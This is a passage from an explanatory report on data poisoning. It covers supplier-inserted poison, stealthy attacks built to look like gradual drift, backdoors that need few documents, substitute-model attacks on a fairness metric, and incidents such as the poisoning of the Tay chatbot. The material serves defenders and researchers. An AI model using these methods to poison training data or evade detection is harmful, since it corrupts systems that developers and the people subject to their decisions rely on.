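A company that sells or publishes a dataset can add records, flip labels and edit features before anyone else sees the data. A hash or signature from the supplier proves only that the file has not changed since the supplier signed it. The NSA guidance therefore recommends that developers ask suppliers to certify that their data contain no known poison, and that developers run their own checks. Buying new labels for a random sample would expose widespread flipping but probably miss fifty altered images among 50,000.

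Some of the guidance's advice is weaker against careful attackers. It treats a slow decline in accuracy as a sign of change in the world and an abrupt one as a sign of tampering. But the stealthy regression attacks by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show that an attacker may accept less damage to avoid notice, and the result could look like a slow decline. The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned records, which should dilute an indiscriminate attack. However, Souly and colleagues later found that the number of documents needed for a backdoor stays nearly constant as the training set grows.

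### How much does the attacker know?

Most of the attacks on classifiers described so far assume that the attacker knows the clean data and the training method. It is most plausible that the attacker knows the data when the dataset is public. In split-view poisoning, the attacker can inspect the fixed list of URLs before deciding which domains to buy. The training method may also be public if the developer releases code or follows a standard recipe.

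The bank employee who selects applications knows the data but may know nothing about the model. Annotators see only the items assigned to them. A product reviewer can read earlier reviews but can't see the full clean set, because more reviews will arrive before training.

Attackers who lack this knowledge can design poison against a substitute model. Solans and colleagues tested this with an attack on disparate impact, which compares how often two groups receive a favourable prediction. If the bank approves 30% of a disadvantaged group and 50% of everyone else, the ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold in a US guideline. Their program starts from real records with flipped labels, then changes the features in small steps to lower the ratio. It can set the features to any value within the range seen in the training data, so the poisoned records are crafted points.

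Solans and colleagues tried the attack on synthetic data and on more than 6,000 records used to predict reoffending. In one version, the attacker knew the training data and the model. In the other, the attacker trained a substitute on separate records from the same distribution and never queried the real model. They report that both versions were effective.

An attacker may therefore not need the exact training set, but still needs similar records, which are easy to collect for product reviews and hard for an outsider to get for loan applications. The substitute model also has to resemble the real one, as Geiping and colleagues showed when their attack worked poorly against a different type of image network.

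Chang and colleagues also describe an algorithm that substitutes an ordinary classifier for the fair one. The attacker then doesn't have to imitate how the bank enforces its fairness rule, but still uses the clean data to measure how each candidate record would affect the fairness gap.

### Incidents on record

Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning cases, all from before 2025. In one, from 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day by adding their own text. In another, from around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. These attackers clearly added records, but Vassilev and colleagues don't explain how the emails were labeled, so it is unclear whether label flipping was involved.

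In the third case, someone submitted many slightly different versions of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that ransomware family. The attack both added records and changed features. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, so the attackers could supply training data without breaking into a stored dataset.

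The NSA guidance bases its warnings about web-scale datasets on the 2023 research by Carlini and colleagues, not on incidents. It groups those risks by how the data were collected, so it doesn't show which of the three capabilities is most common in practice. The guidance and the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues both date from the first half of 2025, so neither covers later cases.

None of the three recorded cases involved an insider who selected real records. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an investigator examining the training set would find only genuine records with their original labels.
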